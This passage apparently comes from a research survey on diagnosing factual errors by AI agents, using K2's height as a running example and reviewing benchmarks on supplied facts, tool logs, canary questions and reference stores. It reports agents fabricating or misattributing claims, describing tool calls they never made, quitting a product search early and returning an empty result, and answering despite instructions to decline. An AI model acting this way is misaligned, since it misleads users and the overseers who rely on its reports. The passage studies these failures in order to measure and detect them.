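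Missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors that supplied facts fix either, because a supplied fact can give away part of the method. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACK, a benchmark that gives models the facts they lack for a larger problem. One of its maths problems asks for the area of a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 6. A supporting fact is that a right triangle with hypotenuse 5 and one leg of 3 has another leg of 4. This fact also suggests cutting the original triangle in half, which is most of the reasoning. Similarly, if a prompt lists exactly the three mountains above 5,500 metres, the agent no longer has to select them.

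Supplying facts also removes the need to search for them. An agent that would have found K2's height by searching, but never searched, will make fewer errors when the height is in its prompt. The drop in errors then reflects failure to search as well as lack of knowledge.

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested four open models as agents on nine tasks from the records of an air-drying plant, and scored each answer by the share of points it earned. The agents averaged 0.566 when they had only the names and units of the plant's measurements, and 0.777 with a text about the plant in the prompt. They averaged 0.597 when the plant's documents were available only through a search tool, although the documents contained more information than the text. The agents used the search tool in only 21 of 108 trials. An evaluator who supplies facts as files or through a tool should therefore check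 the log to see whether the agent read them.

Sentence order mattered too. Shuffling the text's sentences lowered the average to 0.685, so the same facts gave little more than half the gain. The benefit still depended on content. In the three tasks whose answers the text stated, the agents avoided the most tempting mistake 45 to 70 percentage points more often. In two diagnosis tasks where the text lacked the relevant lesson, the changes were +13 and −3 points.

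Extra text can also lower a model's accuracy. Du and colleagues padded 1,000 exam questions to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite all the relevant evidence for 970 of them, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 24.2%. Padding with blank space also lowered accuracy, so irrelevant content wasn't the only cause. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Two heights add almost nothing to a prompt, but a long table or a set of documents might add enough text to lower accuracy.

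A control text of the same length would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of reading more. *Split the Labor* (2026) had no such control. A system that received strictly more information scored 0.534, compared with 0.587 for one that received less. The researchers could not explain the difference, because its text was also longer and they had only 33 cases. For the mountain table, the control could list the heights of two mountains that the task doesn't mention.

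### When supplying information makes answers worse

The *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), from ByteDance Seed and the research community M-A-P, varies the information a model receives across four conditions. Its questions come from recent theoretical papers, and for each question doctoral students listed the concepts, theorems and formulas needed to answer it. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 models.

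| What the model receives | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The question alone | 55.9% |
| The question and the necessary concepts | 75.4% |
| The question and documents that contain the concepts | 62.9% |
| The same documents mixed with others on the same topic | 51.2% |

Giving the model the concepts removes 19.5 points of error, but 24.6 points remain. Making it extract the concepts from documents adds 12.5 points of error, and including the irrelevant documents adds another 11.7. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.2% to 53.7%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 65.8% to 71.1%.

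The researchers suggest that documents disrupt reasoning that would have worked from memory. Truncation may also contribute. To fit the models' limits, the test shortened any text longer than 30,000 characters by removing the middle, which may have contained the evidence.

The selection of questions also affects the gaps. The authors kept a question only if a test model failed it three times without the concepts and, in three attempts with them, both succeeded and failed at least once. If the model always succeeded with the concepts, they made the question harder or dropped it. The selection therefore guaranteed that the concepts would help and that some errors would remain, at least for the models used in the selection.

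The remaining errors include missing concepts as well as bad reasoning. A judge model labelled samples of wrong answers from five of the models whose prompts contained every necessary concept. On average, it recorded a missing core concept 9.2 times per model and a reasoning error 8.4 times.

TRACK is closer to a test of a single table because it first identifies which facts each model lacks. Feng and colleagues split 1,500 problems into small facts and asked each model about every fact ten times. They counted a fact as unknown if the model's most frequent answer was wrong, then added only the unknown facts to the problem. The table gives the share of correct final answers without and with those facts.

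| Model | Chains of Wikipedia facts | Programming | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6% → 34.0% | 29.3% → 27.1% | 40.4% → 40.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 26.8% → 91.6% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 85.0% → 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8% → 93.7% | 48.0% → 49.2% | 94.0% → 98.7% |

Feng and colleagues stress that supplying updated facts can make performance worse. When they only added the missing facts to the prompt, however, the drops in this table were within the margin of error. Performance dropped more clearly when they also changed something else. For example, Llama's accuracy on the Wikipedia questions fell from 32.6% to 22.0% with a method that stored the facts in an external memory and split each question into parts.

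Irrelevant facts hurt some models more than others. Feng and colleagues also used a stricter score, which requires a right answer and reasoning that contains every necessary fact. On the Wikipedia questions, a small Qwen model scored 83.6% when the prompt supplied only the facts it was missing for that question, but 22.2% when the prompt also included the missing facts for 499 other questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored 70.8% in both cases.

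The Wikipedia column shows why a large remainder should be interpreted carefully. Llama and Qwen started from similar scores and received whatever facts they lacked, but only Qwen improved much. Llama's 66% remainder seems to come largely from failing to use the facts, since its reasoning contained all the necessary ones in only 13.2% of cases. The programming results are better evidence of a problem beyond missing facts. OpenAI's o4-mini used every necessary fact in 77.0% of the programming problems, but it also produced a working program in only 40.6%.

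### When memory overrides the supplied fact

An agent that has learned that K2 is 8,511 metres high may keep writing that number after reading the correct figure, 8,611. Researchers study this kind of conflict by deliberately giving models false information. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, give the example of asking where the Eiffel Tower would stand if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the tower is in Paris.

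The study tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes-no questions about causes, where guessing would get half right. When the supplied premise agreed with common knowledge, the models answered 90–100% correctly. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, accuracy was between 60% and 75%. When it contradicted common knowledge, accuracy fell to about 50%.

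Some of those errors may be misunderstandings of the task. In one question, the supplied fact is that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the model is asked whether excessive rain promotes the growth of cacti. A model that answers from real-world knowledge gets the question wrong under the benchmark's rules, but its reasoning isn't necessarily bad. An evaluator who supplies a false fact should tell the model explicitly to treat it as true for the task.

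Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this ambiguity in *MemoReason*. They wrote questions about 100 Wikipedia passages, then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones while keeping the structure of each passage. The models were given the passage with the questions in both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models were 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points less accurate on the invented versions. When the researchers varied the share of details they replaced, accuracy was lowest at around half and partly recovered when all were replaced. A mixture of familiar and invented details therefore seems harder for the models than details that are all invented.

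But the models rarely fell back on the remembered answer, since only 1.0–3.2% of their wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the answer to the original version. Familiar facts help models in some less direct way, which the study does not identify. Checking wrong answers against the original ones helps researchers avoid blaming memory for every failure to follow a supplied fact.

For the mountain table, the evaluator can make that check by supplying a false height. Suppose the evaluator tells the agent to treat K2 as 8,411 metres high and Everest as 8,849. An agent that uses the supplied heights will give a difference of 438 metres. If it gives 238, it has probably used K2's true height from memory, and if it gives 338, it has probably gone back to its own false height. Supplying the true height, 8,611, can't show whether the agent used the supplied figure or remembered it on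 the second attempt, because it would write 238 either way.

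## How are errors sorted when the agent can search and use tools?

An agent with tools can get a false height for K2 from memory, a bad page, a copying mistake or a faulty conversion. Checking the answer against the store reveals the error but not its source, because the store has no record of where the agent got its number.

The tool log records every call the agent makes to a tool and everything the tool returns. With the log, an evaluator can compare the agent's output, what its tools returned and the hidden reference store.

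### Comparing the output, the log and the store

For each fact field, the evaluator checks the output against the store, then looks in the log for a value of the same property for the same entity. The table shows the main cases for K2, whose true height is 8,611 metres.

| Height in the log | Height in the output | What this shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,511 | No logged tool supplied the false height | Whether the agent remembered, estimated or invented it |
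| 8,511 | 8,511 | The agent had a source for the false height | Whether the agent relied on that source, and whether the store is right |
| 8,611 | 8,511 | The agent had received the true height | Whether it mistyped the number or trusted its memory more |
| None | 8,611 | No logged tool supplied the true height | Whether the agent knew it or guessed |
| 8,611 | 8,611 | The agent had a good source | Whether it needed one |
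| 8,511 | 8,611 | The agent did not copy the tool's number | Whether it corrected the source or made a lucky slip |

A false height is most likely to be a parametric hallucination when nothing in the log supports it, but the evaluator has to rule out a calculation first. Suppose the log gives K2's height as 28,251 feet and the agent writes 8,475 metres. That number isn't in the log, but the agent got it by multiplying the feet by 0.3 instead of 0.3048. The error is a reasoning failure, even though the schema lists height as a fact field. Suppose instead that the agent writes 8,511 and no value in the log leads to that number. A closed-book follow-up can help, since a model that keeps answering 8,511 without tools probably wrote it from memory the first time too.

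When the output and the log agree on a height for K2 that differs from the store's, the agent may have trusted a bad page, or the store may be wrong, for example because it is out of date. If another page in the log gave the correct height, 8,611 metres, the agent chose badly between the two, which is a different fault from never having seen the correct one. The evaluator must also check which mountain the logged height belongs to. An agent that enters 8,080 metres for K2 may have copied the correct height of K5 from K5's page.

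If the log contains the right height but the output doesn't, the usual explanation is a transcription error, meaning the agent changed the correct value while copying it. Swapped digits or a value from the next row support that explanation. If the model also gives the output's wrong value, 8,511, in closed-book tests, it may instead have replaced the tool's value with one it learned in training.

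Calculators and programs need separate treatment because they process whatever the agent types into them. If an agent reads 8,611 but types 8,511 into a program that subtracts it from Everest's 8,849, the program correctly returns 338. The log then contains 338, so an evaluator that simply searches the log would count the wrong difference as supported. The evaluator should treat only results that bring in outside data as sources, and trace every number the agent typed back to one of those sources.

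The log also helps explain blank fields. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on office tasks in simulated services such as email, calendars and an online shop. One agent had to list all products that met certain criteria. The log shows that it fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Without the log, the empty file it produced would look like the result of a careful search that found nothing.

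### Can the evaluator trust the log?

An agent can describe a search it never ran, so the evaluator needs a log that the agent can't write to. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the program running the tools sign a receipt for each call with a secret key. The receipt records the tool, a fingerprint of its input and output, the number of results and the main facts returned. A checker then compares the agent's claims with the receipts, which takes less than 15 milliseconds per response.

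Basu tested this on 1,800 responses, 1,200 of which contained deliberately inserted errors. The checker caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 89.1% of altered facts, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. It also flagged 4% of the clean responses. That rate is low for this test, but false alarms matter more when errors are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 responses had an error, the checker would flag about 46 of them at its overall detection rate of 91%, along with 38 clean ones. Real errors may also be harder to catch than inserted ones.

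A valid receipt shows what the tool returned, which may be false. Of the claims Basu's system rated fully verified, 98.7% were correct, and most of the exceptions came from tools that returned wrong data. Only a comparison with the store would catch those errors. Receipts don't test reasoning either, so an agent could cite two genuine heights and subtract them incorrectly.

Log entries are more often missing than forged. Many commercial agents don't give evaluators a full log. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, had to reconstruct the activity of five commercial research agents from their web pages, and Grok's page did not show its planning steps. If the log lists only the addresses of the pages an agent opened, the evaluator has to fetch those pages again, and they may have changed. A height that seems to have no source may have come from a search preview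 or an earlier session that the log left out.

### Correct data that the agent changes

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (2026), Tung Hoang of the travel company AwardWise measured what happens when a model rewrites correct tool results for the user. In the first study, Hoang gave the company's agent lists of flights that its tools had already retrieved, with a fixed instruction to present them. The study ran 50 queries in four conditions, or 200 trials. In three conditions, the model wrote the list out in a different format. In the fourth, the program sent the tool's data straight to the user's screen.

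The three formats that passed through the model scored 0.87 to 0.89 on average, which Hoang describes as 11–13% of cells corrupted. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. Sending the data directly, without passing it through the model, gave a perfect score by design. The agent didn't have to search or interpret a request, so the test isolates the rewriting step and can't show what share of errors in a complete task comes from rewriting.

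The scoring rule, which Hoang's second study explains, gives zero to any table with the wrong number of rows, even if every cell in it is correct. The 11–13% figure is therefore not the share of cells the model altered. If 5 of 50 tables each lost one row and the model copied everything else perfectly, the average score would be 0.90, which would count as 10% corruption even though no value changed. To diagnose the cause, an evaluator should count changed cells and missing rows separately.

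The follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two versions of the agent in 24 conversations, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one version, the model read the full table of flights and rewrote it after each request, for example to show only morning departures. In the other, the model chose the filter settings, and a program applied them to the stored table and displayed the result. The first version got 45.7% of 339 turns completely right, and the second got 92.3%. With partial credit for tables that had the wrong number of rows, the scores were 82.7% and 98.2%.

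Table size had a large effect on accuracy. For each of six routes, Hoang cut the same long table to different lengths and asked for only the afternoon departures. When the model rewrote the table itself, it was completely right in 83% of runs with 5 rows and 6% with 100 rows. The version that used a program made no errors in 93 runs. Stronger models handled longer tables. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed at fewer than 10 rows, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not until about 198. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well handle longer tables.

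These failures aren't all transcription errors, because the model also had to decide which flights left in the afternoon. If a flight is missing, the model may have dropped it while copying or wrongly filtered it out. A changed price is easier to diagnose, since filtering shouldn't alter prices. The version that used a program couldn't alter a price, but the model sometimes chose the wrong filter and displayed the wrong flights. Every cell would then match both the log and the store, so finding the mistake would require checking which rows belong in the table.

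Hoang also traced individual values from turn to turn and found that corrupted values carried over because the model worked from the last table it had written. An evaluator should therefore compare each cell with the tool's original result. If the agent changes 8,611 to 8,511 in its first table and copies 8,511 into the second, comparing the two tables would not reveal the error.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar change in a sensor reading. An agent correctly read the vibration of machine M006 as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. They saw such distortions both in later reasoning and when agents wrote code. The distortions were more common when agents had more text to handle, but they don't report a rate. Here the evaluator should search the log for 2.46. If it is another machine's reading, the agent probably looked at the wrong row. If it appears nowhere, the agent made it up or garbled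 the original.

Their overall results don't give the missing rate, because each task is scored only as a pass or a fail. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of tasks with about 8,000 tokens of relevant data and 14.7% with 256,000 tokens, but forgotten instructions and incomplete searches contributed to that fall. One remedy, similar to Hoang's, let the model write programs that passed data directly between tools. This raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 38.7% to 49.3% at 128,000 tokens, but it also gave the model less text to read, so better copying may explain only part of the gain.

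### Questions the documents can't answer

An evaluator can test whether an agent is answering from memory by asking a question that its documents don't answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) calls such questions knowledge-gap canaries. The researchers tested three commercial systems that answer questions from a customer's documents. They gave all three the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each of 1,000 factual questions. They then found that 18 of the documents lacked the answer, kept those 18 questions as canaries, and asked each one three times.

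| System | Canary trials answered | Correct answers among these |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |
| OpenAI | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |

Across the three systems, 45 of the 74 answers were correct. A grader with only the reference answers would have passed all 45, although the documents supported none of them. On the full set of questions, Gemini had the highest accuracy (96.8%), partly because it almost never declined to answer.

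The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but the results don't show that its system beat OpenAI's on the canaries, since the two differed by only one question out of 18. After the test, Do Rosario and colleagues also found that the instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer had reached the other two systems but not their own. Gemini therefore answered almost every canary despite being explicitly told not to.

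Whether a true answer from memory counts as an error depends on the task. For example, Do Rosario and colleagues deduct four points for any answer to a canary, true or false, because customers expect answers from their own documents. Someone who wants a complete table of mountains, however, might accept K2's correct height from memory. The evaluator can record the field as true but unsupported and let the reader decide whether to count it as an error. In Basu's test, 71.2% of claims with no tool evidence were correct, so treating every unsupported value as false would have mislabeled most of them.

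Canaries should be mixed with answerable questions, because an agent that refuses everything would pass a test made only of canaries. Zhan and colleagues asked six research agents 25 answerable questions and 25 that they had altered to have no answer. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either attempt was right. Salesforce's agent correctly rejected 80% of the impossible questions but answered none of the answerable ones. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on each set, and Gemini's never rejected an impossible question.

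Canaries also require the evaluator to control what the agent can read. On the open web, the evaluator can't be sure that no page gives K2's height. With a fixed collection of documents, the evaluator can remove the height from all of them, but must also remove equivalent facts, such as the height in feet or how much shorter K2 is than Everest.

Most of the wrong answers outside the canaries came with sources attached. CustomGPT.ai's system gave 64 such answers in about 3,000 attempts, and 98% of them cited a source. Gemini gave 70, all with retrieved text. But the retrieved text may have covered the right subject without answering the question, and the model may have filled the gap from memory. To tell a bad source from an unsupported claim, an evaluator has to look for the value the model gave in the retrieved text.

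Zhan and colleagues make that distinction for prose reports. They break each report into claims and check every claim against the documents it cites. If those don't support it, they search everything else the agent retrieved. They count the claim as misattributed if another retrieved document supports it, and as fabricated if none does. Perplexity's agent had the lowest rate of fabricated claims, at 9.8%, and Grok's had the highest, at 15.1%. Misattributed claims ranged from 7.5% for OpenAI to 21.4% for Salesforce, whose fabrication rate was among the lowest. A combined score would have made Salesforce's agent look the most prone to fabrication of the six, when its main problem was citing the wrong document.

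The small differences between agents mean little, since the automated checker was wrong on 4.8% of claims in one standard test and 12.7% in another. The researchers also chose tasks that had produced many hallucinations in earlier trials, so rates on ordinary tasks are probably lower. "Fabricated" here means unsupported by anything the agent retrieved. Without a reference store, the label covers a height the agent gave from memory, whether or not it is correct.

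### How much do search agents rely on memory?

A value that appears in the log may still have come from the agent's memory. An agent that already believes K2 is 8,611 metres high can search for that number, find a page that confirms it and leave a log that shows a source for the value. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu investigate how often this might happen. They began by taking away agents' search tools and testing them on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that are supposed to require many web searches.

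Without search, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search, MiniMax reached about 73% and DeepSeek about 70%. These scores are close, but search added 49 points for DeepSeek and only 29 for MiniMax.

Those closed-book scores show what the models could answer from memory, but the models may not have relied on memory when they could search. To test this, the researchers gave agents a fixed collection of documents and removed everything that supported the right answers, leaving irrelevant and misleading documents. Average success across six models was 26.1% without tools and 6.2% when the models searched this collection. The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses and lose direction when they find no confirmation.

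The result also shows that the agents didn't just write down what they remembered, or they would have kept most of their 26.1%. Some may have abandoned a correct answer for lack of evidence, and others may have accepted a wrong one from a misleading page. The scores don't distinguish these cases, though the first is arguably what a cautious agent should do. When the log is empty, memory is a likely source of any value the agent wrote, but an agent won't necessarily write everything it remembers.

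Agents seem to rely on memory when choosing what to search for. In more than half of all queries, the key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved. When a search returned a document that supported the answer, agents used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

Models get little help from memory on questions about recent facts. The researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depended on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both sets. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, DeepSeek v3.2 went from the bottom on BrowseComp to the top on the new questions. An evaluator can also use recent facts to make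 memory an unlikely source of an answer, but only until newer models have learned them.

For older facts, the evaluator can again supply a false height, this time through the search tool instead of the prompt. An agent that still writes the true height probably used its memory, provided that no other page gave that height. This helps the evaluator tell whether a true and supported value came from memory or from the search, which isn't possible from an unaltered log. The altered run can't count towards the agent's accuracy, because an agent that trusts a normally reliable tool has done nothing wrong.

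*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the log with closed-book questions. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions that require facts from a chain of Wikipedia pages. For example, an agent can find the father of the footballer Kane Cornes by going from Kane to his brother, then to their stepmother, then to her husband. The benchmark hides each name until the agent has visited the page before it, so the agent can't skip the chain with a lucky search.

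Afterwards, the evaluator checks which pages the agent visited and asks the model directly for any fact the agent didn't look up. The agent had enough information if the pages and the model's memory together cover the chain, or if it found a different route that supports the answer. GPT-5 had enough information for 79% of the questions but answered only 50.5% correctly, so missing information can't explain all of its failures.

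Song and colleagues then examined why agents with enough information still failed. In some cases, the model knew a fact when asked separately but didn't use it during the task. In others, it could answer from a clean set of the relevant evidence but not from its own cluttered record of searches. GPT-5 failed in the first way in 17.7% of the cases where it had enough information, and in the second way in 32.9%. Averaged over all 25 models, however, unused knowledge was more common by about 10 percentage points. The models date from 2025, and the researchers had dropped any question that a strong model could answer from memory, so these rates may not apply to current agents or familiar facts.

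### Finding the faulty step

Another way to diagnose an agent is to give a language model the full record of a run and ask which step went wrong. *AgentHallu* tests how well models do this. Its 693 runs come from seven agent programs and average 7.6 steps. In 443 of them, the agent gave a plausible but wrong final answer. The step the model must find is the earliest one whose correction would have made the final answer right.

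Ten annotators trained in AI identified that step in each failed run, using suggestions from language models. They initially agreed on it 77.9% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows how often the five proprietary models in the test named the same step.

| Type of error | Average of five models | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 26.9% | 31.3% (GPT-5) |
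| Retrieval | 34.6% | 45.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Reasoning | 54.9% | 64.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Wrong information from the user | 47.9% | 61.6% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Tool use | 11.6% | 19.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| All errors | 35.7% | 41.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Random guessing would find 8.7% of the responsible steps. For tool use, the five models averaged 11.6%, and Gemini scored 14.6%. The paper's summary gives the 11.6% average beside Gemini's overall score of 41.1%, which makes the average look like Gemini's own score for tool use.

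GPT-5 did slightly better than 41.1% when the researchers showed it one step at a time and stopped at the first error it reported. This raised its accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens. With the usual prompt, GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps but only 23.9% of runs with eleven or more.

These scores probably understate how well models would do on ordinary failures, because the researchers excluded every run on which four judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed. The models are also more than a year old.

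A later study suggests that more structure helps. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns each record into a graph that links every search query, and each part of the final answer, to the earlier results that support it. It links anything without a visible source to a node for prior knowledge. A language model draws most of the links, and its links had an F1 of 86.0% when compared with human-drawn graphs of 100 runs.

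Sang and colleagues then scored each graph on whether the evidence had a suitable structure, whether it covered the question's conditions and how much the answer relied on prior knowledge. Over 1,350 runs by five agents, these scores correctly predicted 77.6% of the time whether the final answer was right. GPT-5.2 predicted this correctly 73.8% of the time after reading the full record. Predicting whether an answer is right is a different task from naming the step responsible for an error, so these figures don't show progress on *AgentHallu*.

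On one set of questions, the combined score ranked a correct run above an incorrect one with a probability of 0.840 when it counted only unsupported prior knowledge that fed into the answer, compared with 0.777 when it counted such knowledge anywhere in the run. A false belief does little harm if it is on a path the agent abandons. Some correct answers also depended on unsupported knowledge that happened to be true. The graphs can't show unlogged influences, such as a remembered height that the agent uses without stating it to choose between two pages.

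The faulty step is much easier to find when the output table has a separate field for each fact. Suppose an agent reads 8,611 in step 3, types 8,511 into a program in step 6 and reports a difference of 338 in step 7. Checking the table against the store shows that 8,511 is false. An automated search of the record can then find that 8,511 first appears in step 6, so no model has to judge where the error occurred.

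The mistake that causes a false value can come before the value first appears. If the agent requests the page for K5 by mistake and enters 8,080 from it for K2, the number first appears when the tool returns the page, but the mistake was the request. Several of the tool errors in *AgentHallu* are of this kind, such as calling a tool with the wrong input or omitting a call the agent should have made. The evaluator can find some of these errors by checking which entity the agent requested in each call, but often has to judge whether the agent should have made another call.

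*AgentHallu*'s definition of the responsible step also suggests a test. The evaluator can restore the agent's record up to step 6, replace 8,511 with 8,611 and let the agent continue. If the agent then reports 238, but keeps reporting 338 when it continues from the uncorrected record, the typing error caused the wrong difference.

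## What should the reference store contain, and who may see it?

An evaluator has to know what the agent could read before tracing a false value to the agent's memory, a bad page or a copying error. There are three possible arrangements, and the same verdict means something different under each. In a closed-book test, the agent has no source. With a shared database, the agent looks facts up in the same records the evaluator uses to check them. On the open web, the agent searches freely and the evaluator keeps a separate store.

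| Arrangement | What a wrong fact field can mean | What a right fact field can mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed-book | The agent misremembered, estimated or invented the value | The agent remembered the value or guessed well |
| Shared database | The agent didn't look the value up, confused two records or changed the value | The agent looked the value up or already knew it |
| Open web | Any of the above, or the agent found a false page, or the store is wrong | The agent found the value or already knew it |

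If the agent and the evaluator share a database, the facts aren't hidden from the agent, so a match is weak evidence that the model could have produced them without looking them up. The evaluator can still hide the values of the derived fields and the rules for checking them.

### The three arrangements in travel planning

In a travel plan, a flight's departure time is a fact field, and the total cost of the trip is a derived field.

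*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents six tools for searching nearly four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, which the researchers had collected from the internet. The evaluation checked each plan against the same records and counted anything outside them as a hallucination. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, passed this check on 31–37% of plans when it had to search for itself and on 72–79% when the researchers put the necessary information in its prompt.

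Much of that gap came from incomplete searching. For three-day trips, the agent noted an average of 0.7 flight searches, compared with 2.0 in the reference plans. Xie and colleagues conclude that agents without enough information either make details up or leave them out.

But "outside the database" covers several errors. Under this rule, an agent that remembers a real restaurant missing from the records has hallucinated. Some of the failures with the information supplied were mix-ups, such as using the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, which puts a genuine number in the wrong field. Neither version of the test was closed-book. Without the tools or the supplied information, nearly every fare in the plan would be a guess.

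A fixed database can't check live prices. When Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced TravelPlanner's tools with Google search, they needed a new measure. Their "no hallucination rate" is the share of plans in which all the information came from the search results and was accurate. A separate language model with its own search tool judged the accuracy. After three turns with feedback, the rate was over 92% for ATLAS, a team of agents, and 76% for the simpler ReAct agent.

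This measure tests both whether a value came from the search and whether it is accurate, and a field check should keep those questions apart. A correct hotel price fails if the agent remembered it instead of finding it in the search, and so does a price copied faithfully from a false page. Fares can also change between the agent's search and the judge's. An evaluator who saves the pages the agent opened can at least determine what the agent read.

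*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the facts but hides the requirements. The agent queries a fixed set of records on 40 Chinese cities, and the evaluator uses the same records to check opening hours, connections and costs. For each of the 570 turns in the test conversations, a hidden state records whether the agent should offer a plan, ask a question or report that no plan is possible. It also lists the requirements that apply, some of which come from rules the researchers derived from the traveller's profile. The agent sees the profile but not the rules.

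If a derived field is supposed to test reasoning, the agent needs to be given the rule behind it or be able to work it out. Suppose a profile describes a traveller who tires easily, and a hidden rule allows two kilometres of walking a day. An agent that plans three kilometres breaks a limit it could only have guessed, but it hasn't stated a false fact, and its reasoning may be sound.

### Real facts or invented ones?

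Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TREK*, also use a shared database for travel planning, but they invented its records. About half of the 212,530 records are flights, and the rest are hotels, attractions and rental cars. They invented the data mainly because a program can only decide whether a plan is possible if prices, locations, routes and facilities are consistent. Data from real websites changes over time and may not be consistent, and republishing it raises copyright and privacy problems. Inventing the records also let the researchers make sure that 533 of the 800 tasks have a plan that earns full marks and that the other 267 are impossible for a known reason.

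The evaluation fails a plan on truthfulness if even one flight, hotel, attraction or car isn't in the database. It separately checks whether the traveller could carry out the plan, for example whether there is enough time to travel between places. The table gives results for four of the 15 models.

| Model | No invented records | Physically possible plan | Solvable tasks completed perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
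| GPT-5.6 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6% | 14.1% | 4.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.9% | 44.8% | 17.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.3% | 22.9% | 0.4% |

DeepSeek invented records about as rarely as GPT-5.6 but was much worse at arranging genuine ones into a workable schedule, a difference that a single score would hide. GPT-5.6 failed mostly by missing needs that the traveller hadn't stated, which happened in 53.7% of the tasks that had such needs. "Invented" is a slightly misleading label here too, because the program matches flights by number, route and schedule, so an agent that swaps two digits of a flight number fails in the same way as one that makes up the flight.

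Invented facts also change what a closed-book test measures. No model can have memorised the price of a hotel that Qi and colleagues made up, so any price it states without tools is a guess, and the test measures only how willing the model is to invent one. A closed-book question about something real, such as K2, also tests memory.

Including both real and invented facts can help separate guesses from false beliefs. Suppose a model gives heights for 60 of 100 invented mountains and leaves 40 blank. For 100 real mountains, it gives 80 right heights and 14 wrong ones and leaves 6 blank. If it also leaves blank 40% of the real heights it lacks, the 6 blanks suggest that it lacked 15 heights and guessed 9 of them. The other 5 wrong heights would then be false beliefs. This estimate assumes that guesses are always wrong and that, when the model lacks a height, it guesses equally often for real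 and invented mountains. The second assumption is doubtful, because the model may guess less often when a name is unfamiliar.

Mixing invented and real facts in one database can mislead an agent. TREK's flights are invented, but its cities and airports come from a public list of real ones. An agent that reports a real flight it remembers between two of them will fail the truthfulness check, so the instructions have to make clear that only facts in the database count as true.

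Invented records also lose their main advantage once they are published, because newer models can then learn them. Recent real facts, which *LiveBrowseComp* uses, have the same weakness. Real databases have gaps, whereas the creator of an invented one can fill in every field.

### Stores that a program computes

In *HalluWorld*, Liu and colleagues take the facts from simulated rooms, chess games and recordings of command-line sessions. In all three settings, the strongest models had more trouble tracking changes and predicting consequences than reading off visible facts. Extended reasoning didn't always help. In the simulated rooms, Claude Opus 4.6 gave false answers to 5.9% of questions without it and 6.4% with it. Its error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% for reading off visible facts, but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% for predicting consequences.

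Liu and colleagues also vary whether the model sees a room as a list of objects or as a map drawn with text characters. GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 1.1% with lists and 3.1% with maps, and GPT-5.4-mini had rates of 15.4% and 29.0%. Some errors therefore seem to come from the format alone, so an evaluator who compares agents on a shared database should give them all the records in the same format.

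Some rooms contain notice boards that contradict what the model has already observed. When sources disagree, the benchmark's conflict policy gives precedence to direct observation, but models tended to favor the notices.

The chess games are one example of a test on a familiar subject where recall is not the easiest way to answer. Each game starts from a real position, usually followed by 14 random legal moves before the first question. A model that knows the rules of chess well may therefore never have seen the resulting position. A chess engine computes the correct answers.

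*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to office work. It generates a simulated company with customers, contracts, support tickets and recorded calls, whose data agents query through copies of real business software. Code computes the right answers from the same data. Changing the random seed, the number that starts the generator, changes both the data and the answers.

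On 27 questions whose rules the agent could read, the four strongest models got 22 to 25 right when they could run code. GPT-6 Astra got 24 right with code and 8 without it. Gruenbaum and colleagues therefore added eight questions, each of which depends on a fact that no document states and the obvious record contradicts.

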